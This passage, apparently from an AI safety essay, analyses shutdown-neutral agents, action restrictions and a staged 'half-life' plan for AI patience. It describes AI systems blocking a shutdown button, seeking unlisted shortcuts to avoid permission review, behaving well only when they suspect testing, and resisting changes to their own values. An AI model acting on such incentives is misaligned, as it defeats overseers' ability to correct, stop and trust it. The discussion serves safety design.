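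Thornley wants the agent to lack a preference without being indifferent. Someone who is indifferent between two envelopes of cash will prefer whichever one gets an extra dollar. But if someone can't choose between becoming an accountant and becoming a clown, raising the accountant's salary by a dollar probably won't settle the choice. An agent that lacks a preference in this second way violates completeness, an assumption in Thornley's proof that useful agents often have a reason to interfere with the shutdown button.

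Suppose blocking the button lowers the agent's utility by 1 unit and cuts the chance of an early shutdown from 90% to 10%. If the agent leaves the button alone, it gets 1 unit before an early shutdown or 3 before a late one. If it blocks the button, it gets 0 or 2. An ordinary agent blocks the button, because doing so raises its expected utility from 1.2 to 1.8. Thornley's agent compares the two options separately for each shutdown time. Blocking leaves it worse off in both cases, so it doesn't block.

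Cullen and colleagues trained agents along these lines in gridworlds, small simulated mazes where agents collect coins and can press a button to delay shutdown. The training reduces an agent's reward for repeatedly choosing runs of the same length. The agent therefore learns to vary the length at random while collecting as many coins as it can in the time it has. The agents came close to the best possible scores for both varying the length and collecting coins.

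Thorstad objects that such an agent gives up too much. In his example, a run lasts two steps unless the agent presses the button, which extends it to five. An ordinary agent presses the button and collects more coins. The trained agent presses it only about half the time, however many coins the longer run would bring, so the number of coins it can lose has no upper limit. If the short run yields one coin and the long run yields 1,000, the agent averages about 500. As a share of the possible coins, though, the loss can't exceed half when there are only two possible lengths. With ten possible lengths, of which only one is productive, it could reach 90%.

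This design does more to keep the agent easy to shut down than to prevent late harm. Before shutdown, the agent can give full weight to slow risks and late precautions. But each future in Thornley's model ends at shutdown, so the agent's preferences don't cover damage that appears afterwards. Unlike an oracle with a deadline, the agent doesn't know when its concern will end.

A catastrophe that destroys the AI raises another problem. Thornley defines the length of a future by when someone presses the shutdown button. If an AI instead learned to treat every ending as a shutdown, it might accept any risk of destroying everything, itself included, for a small immediate gain. The gain would leave it better off for every possible length of its run, and it would have no preference between the lengths, so its continuation value would not restrain it. Trainers would have to teach the AI to distinguish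 a shutdown from a disaster.

### Keeping irreversible acts out of the AI's hands

People can restrict the AI's actions without changing its values. In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) do this for robots by requiring every action to leave a way back to safety. They start with a small set of states where a simple controller can keep the robot safe indefinitely. They then train a backup controller to return the robot to that set within a fixed time, without an accident on the way. When they train the robot on its task, they replace any action that would make a safe return impossible with the nearest action that keeps it possible.

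The robot discounts its rewards as usual, but the restriction applies in full at every step. A simulated vehicle that had to keep to its lane and a drone that had to fly loops both stayed safe in all tests and outperformed those trained with competing methods. A better backup controller also gives the robot more freedom, because the robot can return safely from more places.

The guarantee depends on having equations that describe exactly how the robot will move. Nobody has such equations for a fishery, a bank's reputation or an aquifer. Outside engineering, people would have to rely on a list of acts that the AI needs permission to take, such as deleting an archive, publishing a dangerous design or discharging waste. The list covers irreversible acts that people recognise in advance. It covers slow risks only if people also limit the total, because each discharge may be harmless on its own.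 It does little to make the AI take precautions against late harm, since the AI can neglect a valve without doing anything on the list.

Asking for permission also takes time, which an impatient AI will hardly ever accept. If its half-life is one hour and a review takes a day, the AI values the result of an approved act at less than a ten-millionth of its full worth. It would rather look for a quick method that isn't on the list. People can reduce this temptation by rewarding the request itself, as they can with other work whose results come late.

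### Lengthening the half-life as trust grows

The original half-life proposal would make the AI more patient in stages. This would gradually fill all three gaps if the AI has good values, but restore its reasons for a takeover if it has bad ones. The proposal therefore depends on what the AI's makers can learn about its values at each stage.

As the example of the two branches showed, an AI that is safe at one half-life may be dangerous at a longer one, so watching it at its present half-life is not enough. Its makers would learn more by testing contained copies at several longer half-lives before changing the AI they rely on. A capable copy might recognise that it is being tested, and the longer its half-life, the more reason it would have to behave well during the test.

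Time is the other constraint. Going from a half-life of one second to one of a year takes about 25 doublings. If the makers observed the AI for ten half-lives at each stage, they would finish the one-week stage after about 20 weeks and the one-year stage after about 20 years. Even ten half-lives may be too short, because an AI will ignore an expected harm a thousand times as large as its gain if the harm comes more than about ten half-lives later, which is just when the makers would stop observing.

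An AI's half-life is probably easier to lengthen than to shorten again. An AI with a half-life of one hour has almost no reason to resist a change planned for next week, since nearly everything it cares about will happen before then. Once its half-life is a year, it has good reason to resist a plan to shorten it again next week. The makers should put the means of reversing the change out of the AI's reach before they lengthen its half-life.
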